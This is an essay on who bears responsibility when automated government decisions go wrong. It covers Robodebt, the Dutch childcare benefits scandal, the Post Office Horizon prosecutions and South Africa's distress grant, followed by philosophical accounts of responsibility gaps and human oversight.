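If staff need a supervisor's permission to disagree with an algorithm but not to agree, they will tend to agree when tired. Allegheny County had such a rule, and although staff often disagreed anyway, they still investigated most of the families the faulty system wrongly flagged. Asking staff for a short written reason whether they agree or disagree would at least make the effort equal.

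The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, discussed these conditions in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025). It warned against assuming that a system is safe just because a person is watching it.

Feedback is the hardest thing to provide, because agencies learn many outcomes late or never. An agency can instead test reviewers on closed files for which it knows the right answer. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. An immigration service could take old cases in which reliable documents later proved someone's age, attach a wrong recommendation to some and a right one to the rest, and mix them into officers' training. It should not do this with live cases, because a false recommendation could harm someone.

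Suppose officers in such a test correct 20 of 50 wrong recommendations and spoil 5 of 50 right ones. They are four times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the software is wrong in 30 per cent of real cases, the ratio has to exceed 2.3, so these officers would remove more mistakes than they added. If it is wrong in 10 per cent, the ratio has to exceed 9, and they would add more mistakes than they removed. In that case, the service could limit overrides to cases where an officer has new evidence, such as a birth certificate or a social worker's report, and run the test again.

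## Who answered when automated public decisions went wrong?

In *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019), a report to the United Nations General Assembly, Philip Alston argued that digital welfare systems often reverse who is accountable to whom. The state should be accountable to its citizens for whether they can afford to live, but under these systems citizens have to prove to the state that they deserve help and have met every condition, often through a website that some of them cannot use.

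Alston, then the UN's special rapporteur on extreme poverty, was also surprised by how little attention governments paid to whether their systems were legal. When officials treat a new system as mere administration and never ask parliament for a law, they miss the debate in which somebody might have noticed its flaws. A government that searches its databases for inconsistencies will probably find some, because confusing rules lead honest people to make mistakes.

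Alston relied on case studies and about 60 submissions from governments, campaigners and academics, which can't show how often automation goes wrong. He also thought the technology could help poor people a great deal. But Australia's automated debt system, which he had cited as a scheme built without regard to the law, collapsed the month after he reported. Official inquiries and courts have since examined that system and similar failures in the Netherlands, Britain and South Africa, so there is now a good record of who knew what and who bore the consequences.

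### Robodebt in Australia

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits every fortnight, and people who earn money in a fortnight get a smaller payment. In July 2015 the government began comparing the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their income in the tax office's records. Software spread the recorded income evenly over the period it covered, often a whole year, and treated the result as the person's actual earnings each fortnight. Officials called this income averaging, and the public came to call the scheme Robodebt.

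Suppose a fruit picker earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit during that time. She has no work for the other 13 fortnights, so she truthfully reports earning nothing and receives a benefit of A$550 a fortnight. She earns A$19,500 over the year, an average of A$750 a fortnight. To keep the sums simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight.

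| Fortnights on benefit | Real income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$750 |
| Benefit due | A$550 | A$250 |
| Benefit paid | A$550 | A$550 |
| Overpaid per fortnight | A$0 | A$300 |
| "Debt" over 13 fortnights | A$0 | A$3,900 |

The software's arithmetic is correct, but it charges her A$3,900 she doesn't owe because it assumes she earned the same amount all year. That assumption is roughly true of a salaried clerk but false for casual workers and students with holiday jobs, who are also the most likely to move on and off benefits.

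The department asked people to explain the discrepancy. If they couldn't, it recorded a debt and could take the money from their later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts. The scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, APRA. The fruit picker might therefore have needed payslips from a farm she had left years earlier.

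In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach put the unlawful debts raised against about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected some A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that Katherine Prygodicz, who led the class action, had twice faced demands for more than A$14,000.

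Several people could have stopped the scheme before it began. In 2015, the Department of Social Services suggested that income averaging would need a new law, but the plan went to cabinet without one. Scott Morrison, later prime minister, was the minister responsible. A royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, found that he "allowed Cabinet to be misled" by not asking what had happened to that warning. Morrison "rejected completely" the finding, according to The New Daily's *Scott Morrison rejects findings he misled government during Robodebt inception* (2023).

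After the letters started going out, the tribunal that hears welfare appeals repeatedly rejected debts based on averaging. Each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the tribunal did not publish these decisions. The department did not appeal to a higher level, where a defeat would have been public. This allowed the department to keep sending the same letters despite losing these cases.

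By the end of 2016, press reports and complaints had made the scheme notorious. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined it in 2017 but did not call for it to end. Victoria Legal Aid later challenged the scheme in court on behalf of Deanna Amato. The scheme ended in November 2019, when the government conceded in that case that her averaged debt was unlawful. In 2020 the government cancelled all debts based wholly or partly on averaging and began to repay the money.

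Catherine Holmes, the former judge who led the royal commission, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The Prime Minister of Australia's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted her verdict. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) made 57 recommendations. It wanted departments to let outside experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, and asked the government to consider a body that would audit them. It also called for important tribunal rulings on social security to be published, which would make it harder for the government to lose cases without the public noticing.

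Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC), which at first declined to investigate and reconsidered only after its inspector criticised how it had made that decision. It published its findings in March 2026. The NACC's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct: Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues in 2015 during work on the cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corruption, including Morrison and the former department head Kathryn Campbell, and referred nobody for prosecution. ACOSS (2026), the national council of welfare organisations, said the findings would be devastating for the victims.

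In 2024 the Public Service Commissioner found that 12 current and former officials had broken the service's code of conduct, but could not punish those who had left. The royal commission had asked for a law that would at least allow a formal disciplinary declaration against former officials.

A 2021 settlement gave the victims about A$112 million. After the royal commission found new evidence of what officials had known, the victims' lawyers reopened the case, and in June 2026 Beach approved another A$475 million. The second settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after a relative's death connected with a Robodebt. The company that funded the case takes A$35 million, which leaves an average of about A$3,500 for each of some 125,000 registered claimants. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government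 at more than A$2.4 billion, more than the debts it had tried to raise.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Working parents in the Netherlands can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax authority pays in advance and checks later. From 2013 the authority used a program to choose which claims to check. The program was trained on earlier claims that officials had marked as correct or incorrect. It gave each new claim a risk score between 0 and 1, and officials examined the highest-scoring claims by hand.

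The score depended partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In its 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, Amnesty International explained that applicants without Dutch nationality received higher scores, and called this racial profiling. Officials reviewed high-scoring files but could not see the reason for the score, so they could not tell whether the program had flagged a suspicious claim or the applicant's nationality. Officials also used nationality without the program. When they suspected some people of one nationality of fraud, they sometimes investigated others of the same nationality.

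A high score led only to a check, and the worst losses came from the rule applied afterwards. If a family received €12,000 for the year and had to contribute €1,000 of its own, but could prove only €800, the tax authority demanded the whole €12,000 back over a €200 shortfall. It read the law as giving such a family no allowance at all, and the country's highest administrative court upheld that reading for years. Officials also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence on thin evidence, which denied them an ordinary repayment plan.

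The authorities first counted about 26,000 affected parents, but by 2025 they had recognised more than 40,000. Some had lost their homes or jobs. Nobody knows how many would have been unaffected if the score had ignored nationality. Officials suspected many of the earliest known victims because they were customers of a childcare agency under investigation. Amnesty's report is therefore strong evidence that the selection was discriminatory, but weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the scandal.

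Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, warned in March 2017 that it had wronged a group of these parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament did not see her memo until 2020. The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of the same families in August 2017. The rest came out mainly because the parents' lawyer Eva González Pérez, two members of parliament, and reporters from *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws persisted.

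In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed the cabinet, the civil service, parliament and the administrative courts. In January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned, and prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality, a payment from one part of the state to another. Each recognised parent is entitled to at least €30,000.

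### The Post Office's Horizon system

In the British scandal the software itself was faulty. From 1999 the state-owned Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system by the computer company Fujitsu, in its branches. The self-employed subpostmasters who ran most branches had to repay losses under their contracts. Bugs sometimes made Horizon report shortfalls that did not exist, and Fujitsu's staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. The Post Office demanded repayment and prosecuted hundreds of people itself, as companies in England and Wales may do. Counting cases brought by other prosecutors, courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015, mostly of theft, fraud or false accounting.

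A change in the law made these cases much easier for prosecutors to win. Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that rule on the advice of the Law Commission, which thought it impractical as computers became more widespread. The courts then returned to an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise.

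A subpostmaster might see a loss of £5,000 on her screen that she cannot explain. Because courts presume that the computer was working properly, the prosecution need not prove the figure is right unless she first produces some evidence of a fault. That evidence is in Fujitsu's error records, which she has never seen. She can ask for them, but the Post Office, which holds the records and is also her accuser, may reply that she hasn't identified any fault that would make them relevant.

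Fujitsu engineers and some people at the Post Office knew of bugs. In July 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that its main expert witness, a Fujitsu engineer, had failed to tell the courts about bugs he knew of. The people convicted with the help of the engineer's evidence did not learn of Clarke's warning until 2020.

*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. Ten years later a group of 555, led by Alan Bates, won in the High Court, where the judge found that the original Horizon had not been "remotely robust". They settled for £57.75 million, most of which went on the costs of the case. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. After a television drama caused a public outcry, Parliament quashed hundreds more by an act passed in May 2024.

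Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. He concluded that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal, and deferred the question of blame to a later volume. By that summer the government had paid more than £1 billion to over 7,000 people. Fujitsu had accepted a moral duty to contribute but had not yet paid. Police had identified suspects but charged no one, and expected no trials before 2028.

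The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on changing the presumption in January 2025. Returning to the old rule would complicate the use of every text message and breath test as evidence, so the ministry proposed to exclude such routine records from the change and focus on evidence generated by software. A reasonable rule for an accounting system would require prosecutors to disclose the list of known faults before relying on its figures, as the Post Office could have done in 2000.

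### South Africa's distress grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, for adults whom the pandemic had left without an income. It now pays R370 a month, less than half of the national food poverty line for 2023. From April 2022 people could apply only online. The social security agency, SASSA, checks applicants against government databases, including those for tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. It also asks banks how much money came into each applicant's account that month, and refuses people who received more than R624.

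Suppose a woman with no income got R700 from her sister to buy a school uniform for the sister's child. The bank check counted this as income, and SASSA refused the grant. She could appeal, but the regulations did not let her submit new evidence, such as a note from her sister.

The databases produced other mistakes because people stayed on them after losing a job or leaving college. In a 2021 report, the research unit SALDRU and a National Treasury team suggested that old employment data were wrongly excluding about 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people. That estimate is rough and predates the 2022 rules, but both sides later accepted in court that the databases were unreliable. Approvals fell from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April, when the new rules began. This was partly because the rules lowered the income limit, which the government raised again a few months later.

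Two campaigning organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, took the government to court with sworn statements from people the system had refused. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), Judge Leonard Twala of the High Court ruled in their favour. He accepted that a public grant needs safeguards against fraud, but found that officials had kept these checks, which SASSA described in its own reports as a "blunt instrument", to reduce the number of people they had to pay. The government knew that more than 18.3 million people qualified but budgeted for 10.5 million.

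Twala ruled that the bank and database checks, the online-only rule and the ban on new evidence were unconstitutional. He limited "income" to money that people receive regularly from work, business or investments, which would exclude the uniform money. He also criticised the social development department and SASSA, which ran the system, for leaving the Treasury to answer most of the case. His order gave no compensation to people the checks had wrongly refused.

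The government appealed, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* describes the arguments. The state's lawyers said that the system handles about 15 million people and that having officials decide instead would cause "administrative paralysis". They also said that applicants excluded by an outdated database could appeal, and that the wider grant the campaigners wanted could cost up to R139 billion a year. Jason Brickhill, for the campaigners, replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for a minority and that the state had quoted the highest possible costs.

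Brickhill's best argument was that a government which cannot afford to help everyone should openly change the rules on who qualifies. A lower income limit would also leave poor people without help, but voters and courts could see it and argue about it. Rationing through inaccurate checks hides the choice and makes who goes without a matter of chance.

*Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that the court had still not ruled as of 25 November 2026. The government has extended the grant to March 2028, and SASSA continues its monthly checks. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley concludes that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful but need monitoring. That is reasonable, though SASSA had already described its own check as blunt and kept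 using it.

### Bad software and bad policy

Horizon and Robodebt failed for different reasons. If Horizon had worked as its owners wanted, it would have shown the correct balances, and hundreds of innocent people would have kept their businesses and their good names. Robodebt did work as its owners wanted, so better programming would not have prevented its unlawful letters.

In the other two cases, a better model or better data would solve only part of the problem. If the Dutch model had not used nationality, its selection would have been fairer, but the repayment rule would still have ruined parents who lacked a receipt. In South Africa, up-to-date databases would prevent many wrongful refusals, but the bank check would still count the uniform money as income, even if it were perfectly recorded.

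Automation still made the bad policies worse. A clerk who averages one fruit picker's income harms one person, and may notice that the picker reported no work that month. Software removes the clerk who might have noticed and applies the same badly wrong rule to everyone, so its errors are consistent rather than noisy.

Judges and officials were also more willing to trust a computer's figure than the person who disputed it. Recipients in Australia had to find old payslips, and subpostmasters had to prove a fault they could not see. This reversal, which Alston described, occurred whether the software was faulty or working.

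### Was responsibility untraceable?

In each country somebody in authority received a clear warning long before the practice ended.

| Case | Warning | What followed | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Department's view that it needed a new law, early 2015 | Government conceded in court, November 2019 | Over 4 years |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Palmen's memo, March 2017 | Top administrative court dropped the all-or-nothing rule, October 2019 | Over 2 years |
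| Horizon | Clarke's advice, July 2013 | Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, April 2021 | Nearly 8 years |
| South African grant | SALDRU and Treasury report, October 2021 | Checks continue during the appeal | Over 5 years so far |

To find out who had received these warnings, investigators needed memos, witnesses and the power to demand them, but they did not need to understand an opaque algorithm. The government gave Holmes's commission more than 958,000 documents, and 115 witnesses testified, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). A person with a debt letter cannot demand such evidence, so the people harmed may be unable to find out who was responsible, even when an inquiry can.

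Horizon comes closest to being a case where the cause of the harm could no longer be traced. Years later, it was often impossible to tell whether a particular shortfall came from a bug, a mistake at the counter or a theft. This is partly why Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk, accepting that it would clear some guilty people too. But even where a shortfall couldn't be explained, it was still clear who had brought the prosecutions and who had kept quiet about the bugs.

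These cases suggest that there were people responsible, but that they mostly escaped the consequences. Taxpayers have funded nearly all the compensation, and many officials had left before anyone established what they had done. This is a more ordinary problem than the one PoKempner feared, which was that automation would leave nobody to hold accountable.

Powers that help investigators uncover the truth can also make it harder to punish wrongdoing. Australia's anti-corruption commission can compel people to answer questions, but in return the law generally keeps those answers out of a criminal trial. The commission explained that key admissions by the two officials were therefore inadmissible, and that the remaining evidence could not prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt. The public learned who had misled whom, which was probably worth the reduced chance of convicting the officials, because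 the scheme's victims had waited years for an explanation.

Many serious failures also break no criminal law. The commission examined particular events in 2015, 2017 and 2018 and cleared four people of corruption, but it did not judge how they handled the scheme as a whole. Beach, who could consider more than corruption, called Robodebt "an abrogation of ministerial responsibility". He was approving a settlement, however, and the claim that officials had knowingly or recklessly abused their powers never went to trial.

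Officials have one serious defence, which is that when many people contribute to a result, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible for it. This is known as the problem of many hands. The Dutch committee's findings fit it well, since ministers, civil servants, members of parliament and judges had all helped to keep the repayment rule in force. The cabinet therefore took responsibility as a group and resigned in January 2021. A year later Rutte was back as prime minister, leading a coalition of the same four parties.

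## Can responsibility disappear when people and machines decide together?

The inquiries into Robodebt and the other scandals found officials who had received clear warnings. But some philosophers think there could be a future scandal for which nobody is morally responsible. If they are right, PoKempner's fear is justified however thorough the inquiry is.

Their argument starts from two conditions that most philosophers place on moral responsibility. The control condition requires that a person caused or helped cause the outcome and was free to act differently. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing. A benefits officer whose computer has disabled the "approve" button lacks control over a refusal. An officer who pays a claim because of a perfect forgery lacks knowledge. But an officer who never opened the file can't plead ignorance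 of its contents, because she should have looked.

### Many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), set out the problem of many hands, which runs roughly like this:

1. To hold an official morally responsible for a policy, we have to connect the policy to something that official did or failed to do.
2. In a modern state, many officials contribute to each policy in many different ways.
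3. It is therefore difficult to say that any one of them is morally responsible for the result.

Thompson concludes that assigning responsibility is hard but not impossible. He rejects two popular shortcuts, blaming whoever is in charge and blaming the organisation as a whole. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) argues that a leader who "takes responsibility" usually suffers little, and that the gesture often ends the search for the people who did the damage. Blaming only the organisation, he argues, either treats all its members as equally guilty or excuses them all. The Dutch cabinet's resignation over childcare benefits had both faults to some degree.

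He prefers to examine what each person did and whether their excuse is any good. Describing the harm narrowly helps. Somebody skipped the usual safety precautions at the well, even if perhaps nobody is responsible for all the environmental damage from an oil spill. Being strict about ignorance as an excuse also helps. Any competent executive knows that crews sometimes ignore procedures, even if the executive may not have known that a particular crew would ignore a particular one.

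Even so, Thompson thinks individual blame does not fully account for the harm. If 40 officials each make a small mistake and 400,000 people receive false debts, the total blame for those mistakes seems too small for the harm done.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied similar reasoning to software in 1996, in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*:

1. Accountability depends on people being willing, or forced, to answer for harm.
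2. Four barriers in computing get in the way:
   - Many hands: large teams and several companies build each system.
   - Bugs: developers treat errors as unavoidable, so no error seems to be anyone's fault.
   - Blaming the computer: people talk as if the machine had made the decision, and stop looking for a person.
   - Ownership without liability: software companies claim the rights of an owner, but their licences deny responsibility for damage.
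3. Accountability will therefore erode as society relies more on computers, unless people act to restore it.

The Post Office scandal is a variation on her third barrier. Officials trusted the computer and blamed the people who used it, which protected the computer's makers just as effectively.

### Learning machines

Thompson and Nissenbaum worry about having too many contributors. Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), worried about having too few people who meet the conditions for responsibility. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual helps to settle the matter. If the machine behaves as the manual describes, its operator is responsible for what happens. If the brakes fail without warning, the operator is not, and people turn to the manufacturer. Matthias argued that machines which learn upset this arrangement:

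1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour well enough.
2. A learning machine changes its behaviour with experience, so neither its maker nor its operator can predict, even in principle, what it will do.
3. Neither of them can therefore fairly bear responsibility for what it does.
4. Society is not going to give up such machines.
5. Society therefore faces a responsibility gap, which traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

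If Matthias is right, the usual remedy for the problem of many hands will not work. With enough documents, investigators can establish who did what, but they can't find a responsible person if there wasn't one.

The argument does not fit most of the systems in earlier sections well. Anyone with the rules could work out by hand what the Public Safety Assessment or Robodebt would do, and neither learned while in use. The second premise is much closer to the truth for today's AI agents, which plan their own steps, use other software and change their plans in response to what they find.

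But people can predict a kind of harm without predicting exactly whom it will affect. Amsterdam's developers could not have predicted that Smart Check would start wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. They did know that a model trained on old investigations might treat some group unfairly, which is why they tested it. Similarly, someone who lets an aggressive dog loose near a playground is responsible if it bites a child, even if they could not have known which child it would bite.

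If Matthias's first premise requires people to foresee the particular error, it is too strict, because we don't ask that of dog owners or surgeons. If it requires them to foresee only the kind of error, the second premise is usually false. A responsibility gap could still open when a system fails in a way no competent person had considered, but each time such a failure is published, it becomes harder for people to claim that they couldn't have foreseen a similar one.

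### Four different gaps

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued in 2021 that people use "responsibility gap" for four separate problems, and that Matthias had described only one of them, the gap in culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | Example in a benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | A model fails in a way nobody could have foreseen |
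| Moral accountability | People's ability to understand and explain their own actions | A caseworker follows a score and can't say why, even to herself |
| Public accountability | Citizens' ability to get an explanation from public bodies | An applicant asks why she lost her benefit, and nobody can tell her |
| Active responsibility | People who know their duties and are able and willing to carry them out | The developer leaves fairness to the agency, and the agency leaves it to the developer |

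Separating the gaps helps explain what went wrong in the Netherlands. Officials could not understand why the risk scores were high or explain them to the parents. That was a failure of accountability, regardless of who deserved the blame for the program. A government can largely close the gap in public accountability, PoKempner's main worry, by keeping records and giving reasons, even when it finds no one to blame.

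In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a theory of how people can keep "meaningful human control" over automated systems, a concept from the debate about autonomous weapons. The theory has two conditions, which *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) describes. Tracking means that a system should respond to relevant human reasons, and tracing means that its behaviour should be traceable to people who understand their role and can bear responsibility for the consequences.

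A system passes the tracking test in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. Robodebt failed this test because the software would demand the same money from people with the same annual income, whether or not they had worked while on benefits. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and be in a position to take responsibility for it.

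Neither condition requires a person to approve every decision, so an automatic payment system could satisfy both. If an officer clicks "confirm" without understanding the software, both conditions may still be unmet. The two conditions are therefore a better test of control than whether there is a human in the loop.

Its weakness is that it doesn't settle whose reasons count. In South Africa, the High Court found that officials had kept inaccurate bank checks to limit how many people they had to pay. The checks served that reason quite well. Calling this a loss of control requires a political and legal judgement that the purpose of the grant mattered more than the officials' wish to save money.

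Baum and colleagues draw a distinction that helps a little, between responding to immediate reasons and following a person's broader plan. A self-driving car may respond perfectly to reasons for braking or changing lanes, yet fail to follow the driver's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. A benefits system can likewise apply each rule correctly and still defeat the purpose of the benefit. Anyone checking such a system should look at both whether each step followed the rules and who ends up without money.

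### Critics of the gap

Many philosophers now deny that AI creates a special gap in responsibility, though they disagree about why. Writing about autonomous weapons in 2019, Johannes Himmelreich disputed the premise about control, arguing that commanders can have enough control to be responsible for what such a weapon does because they are in command. A similar argument would apply to the head of an agency who orders staff to use a risk score.

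Daniel Tigard argued in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that we have several ways of holding one another responsible, and that they can adapt to new technology. Some are forward-looking and aim to correct what went wrong rather than find someone to punish. This is a good reply to the claim that nothing can be done after an unforeseen failure, but it is less helpful to a victim who wants to know whether anyone deserves punishment.

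Trystan Goetze (2022) accepts that the people who build a system may not be to blame for what it does, but thinks they must take responsibility anyway. Parents do something like this when they apologise and pay for a neighbour's window that their child broke. Goetze calls the tie between computing professionals and their systems "moral entanglement".

The comparison seems right for developers but incomplete for public decisions. In Dane County, the recommendations depended on how much misbehaviour the local authorities would tolerate, and programmers could not have taken responsibility for that choice on the county's behalf. If people become entangled by shaping what a system does, then the officials who choose its target and threshold must be entangled too.

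Llorca Albareda argues in *Uncovering the gap* (2025) that AI does not create a new kind of responsibility gap. If only individual people can be responsible, the problem is the old problem of many hands. If a group of people and machines can itself be responsible, the problem is one of collective responsibility, which philosophers also discussed long before AI. Knowing that the problem is old does little to help a family with a false debt.

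Oimann and Tollon (2025) argue in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that the problem lies in how we think about responsibility, not in the technology. They connect the dispute to the question of which comes first, being responsible or our practices of holding people responsible. If being responsible comes first, there may be harms for which no one is to blame. If the practices come first, a society could close the responsibility gap by changing them. Much of the argument between Matthias and his critics is about this question, so more evidence about how AI behaves is unlikely to end it.

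### Too much responsibility?

Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues instead that AI produces too many responsible people. He borrows a story from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a careful lorry driver runs over a child through bad luck. The driver doesn't deserve blame, but if he told the parents that the death had nothing to do with him, they would rightly be appalled. He owes them an account of what happened, and perhaps an apology.

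Kiener calls this duty "strict moral answerability". People have it if they caused or helped to cause a harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they were not at fault. Unlike strict liability in law, it requires people to give an answer, not to accept punishment or pay damages.

He then applies it to a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds up when the road looks clear, and it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Carol and Dan had a duty to guard against crashes, so they are both responsible for it, and the same may be true of testers, regulators and safety consultants.

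Even if each of them made only a small contribution, each still has a duty to answer, though it may be less pressing. Kiener, following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, argues that a person's responsibility does not shrink when more people share it. If two people each give a victim half of a fatal dose of poison, each is responsible for the whole death.

Kiener admits that this creates a new dilemma, because it may be impractical to demand answers from hundreds of people and unfair to single out a few. He suggests that someone suitable can volunteer to answer. Because that person was already answerable, others can then hold them to that without choosing arbitrarily.

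This account fits the public scandals better than Matthias's does, because many people in those scandals owed an explanation. But accountability also requires someone who can judge the explanation. "I did my best" is an acceptable answer from Williams's driver because we know from the story that it is true. The families who received Robodebt letters needed a royal commission to find out whether similar answers from officials were true.

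Some critics will say that answering for what happened is not real moral responsibility, or that blame is still missing. Kiener replies that they must explain why we need blame once we have a fair and workable system for demanding answers, though he allows that blame may be right if the answers reveal a fault. His position seems reasonable for honest accidents. It is harder to accept where officials intentionally misled others, as two did in Australia, because victims have a legitimate interest in seeing deliberate wrongdoing condemned.

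### Duties before anything goes wrong

Kiener's definition relies on duties that exist before the harm. Karen Yeung (2018) bases her approach on such duties in *A study of the implications of advanced digital technologies (including AI systems)*, written for the Council of Europe. Historic responsibility is about who must answer for past events. Prospective responsibility means the duties that come with a role, such as a doctor's duty to check for allergies before prescribing a drug. Yeung argues that a society needs both, because the first repairs harm and the second helps to prevent it.

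Yeung also thinks that the supposed control problem depends on one moral theory, which concentrates on whether the person who acted deserves blame and gives too little weight to the victim's interest in being safe. Other approaches base responsibility on whether somebody took an unreasonable risk, hold a party responsible without fault, or require insurance so that victims are compensated in any case. She regards the choice among these as a matter of social policy for ordinary damage to health or property, but says that responsibility for human rights violations is widely understood to be strict. A state that has denied someone a fair hearing, for example, can't defend itself by showing that nobody meant to.

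This makes Matthias's argument much weaker in practice. Even if no individual deserves blame for an algorithm's mistake, a state can still owe the victim a remedy. Yeung is less impressed by the technology industry's voluntary codes of ethics, which name the right people but usually have no means of enforcement.

Baum and colleagues develop the idea of duties in advance for people who use AI agents. They imagine a research leader whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Over a week, the agent repeatedly turns down meetings, which cuts one student off from supervision. The leader could not have checked every reply without doing the work herself. They would therefore ask whether her instructions protected students, whether she reviewed the results often enough, and whether she corrected the instructions when she saw a problem.

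She might justify the refusals by showing that they were right given more urgent work. Or she might excuse herself by admitting that the instructions were inadequate but showing that she could not reasonably have known this. If she can do neither, she may deserve blame. Baum and colleagues conclude that this closes the responsibility gap and leaves many people responsible, since the developer and the employer also have duties. They add that if nobody can oversee a high-risk system properly, there is a duty not to use it yet.

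Thompson reaches a similar conclusion about government. After a failure, he wants investigators to identify individual mistakes as well as faults in the organisation's design, and then to appoint named people to oversee that design. He criticises the commission on the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 for choosing not to assign individual blame. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which gave reformers little idea of whose job needed to change.

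He notes the irony that solving a problem of too many hands requires adding a few more people. A benefits agency could, for example, give one official the job of checking an algorithm's errors every three months, with the power to suspend it. If she neglected the checks, people would know whom to hold responsible, even if dozens of others had contributed to the harm. She would need the power to suspend the algorithm because otherwise she would have a duty to oversee it but no control over it.

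### One decision under three rules

The way an organisation divides authority can create or remove a gap, even when everyone does exactly the same thing. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, study this with mathematics. In their model, several parties act once each, in a fixed order, and each knows what the earlier ones did. A condition γ (gamma) is true if the outcome is acceptable. Party *i* is responsible if the outcome is bad and this was true when its turn came:

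there is an action for party *i* such that, whatever parties *i* + 1 to *n* do, γ is true

In other words, you are responsible for a bad outcome if you could have guaranteed a better one no matter what anyone did after you. A mechanism has a gap if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible. It has diffusion if two or more parties can be responsible for the same bad outcome, which may tempt each to blame the others.

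A woman who is entitled to a benefit might be denied it after an algorithm gives her a high fraud score, a caseworker recommends refusal, and a supervisor agrees. Who is responsible depends on the agency's rules.

| Rule | Who could have guaranteed payment? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor's decision is final | The supervisor | One responsible party |
| Payment needs approval from both the caseworker and the supervisor | Nobody | Gap |
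| Refusal needs a high score, the caseworker's refusal and the supervisor's refusal | The algorithm, the caseworker and the supervisor | Diffusion |

Under the second rule, the caseworker can say that the supervisor might have refused the claim anyway. The supervisor can say that the caseworker had already refused it, so her approval would have made no difference. The score was only advice, so a lower one would not have guaranteed payment either. Jiang and Naumov describe the same gap in American death penalty cases, where many states spare a prisoner only if both a clemency board and the governor agree.

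Under the third rule, any of the three parties could have prevented the claim from being refused. This rule protects applicants best against wrongful refusal, because all three parties have to make a mistake, but it also lets each party blame the other two. Jiang and Naumov suggest that when an algorithm is responsible, its responsibility should probably pass to its owner or manufacturer for now.

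An agency could close the gap under the second rule by letting the supervisor overturn refusals as well as approvals, which would make the second rule the same as the first. The supervisor would then be solely responsible on paper, but if she has two minutes for each file, she may become a moral crumple zone, blamed for a system she has little real control over. The definition covers what people had the power to do but not what they could have known.

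The definition also depends heavily on the word "guarantee". Suppose the supervisor approves 95 of every 100 claims that the caseworker recommends. By refusing, the caseworker cuts the woman's chance of payment from 95 per cent to zero, yet the definition clears him completely because he could not have guaranteed payment. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which people are responsible if their action made the bad outcome certain. That would make the caseworker responsible and close the gap. The model also leaves out whoever wrote the rule, the person Thompson would most want to identify.

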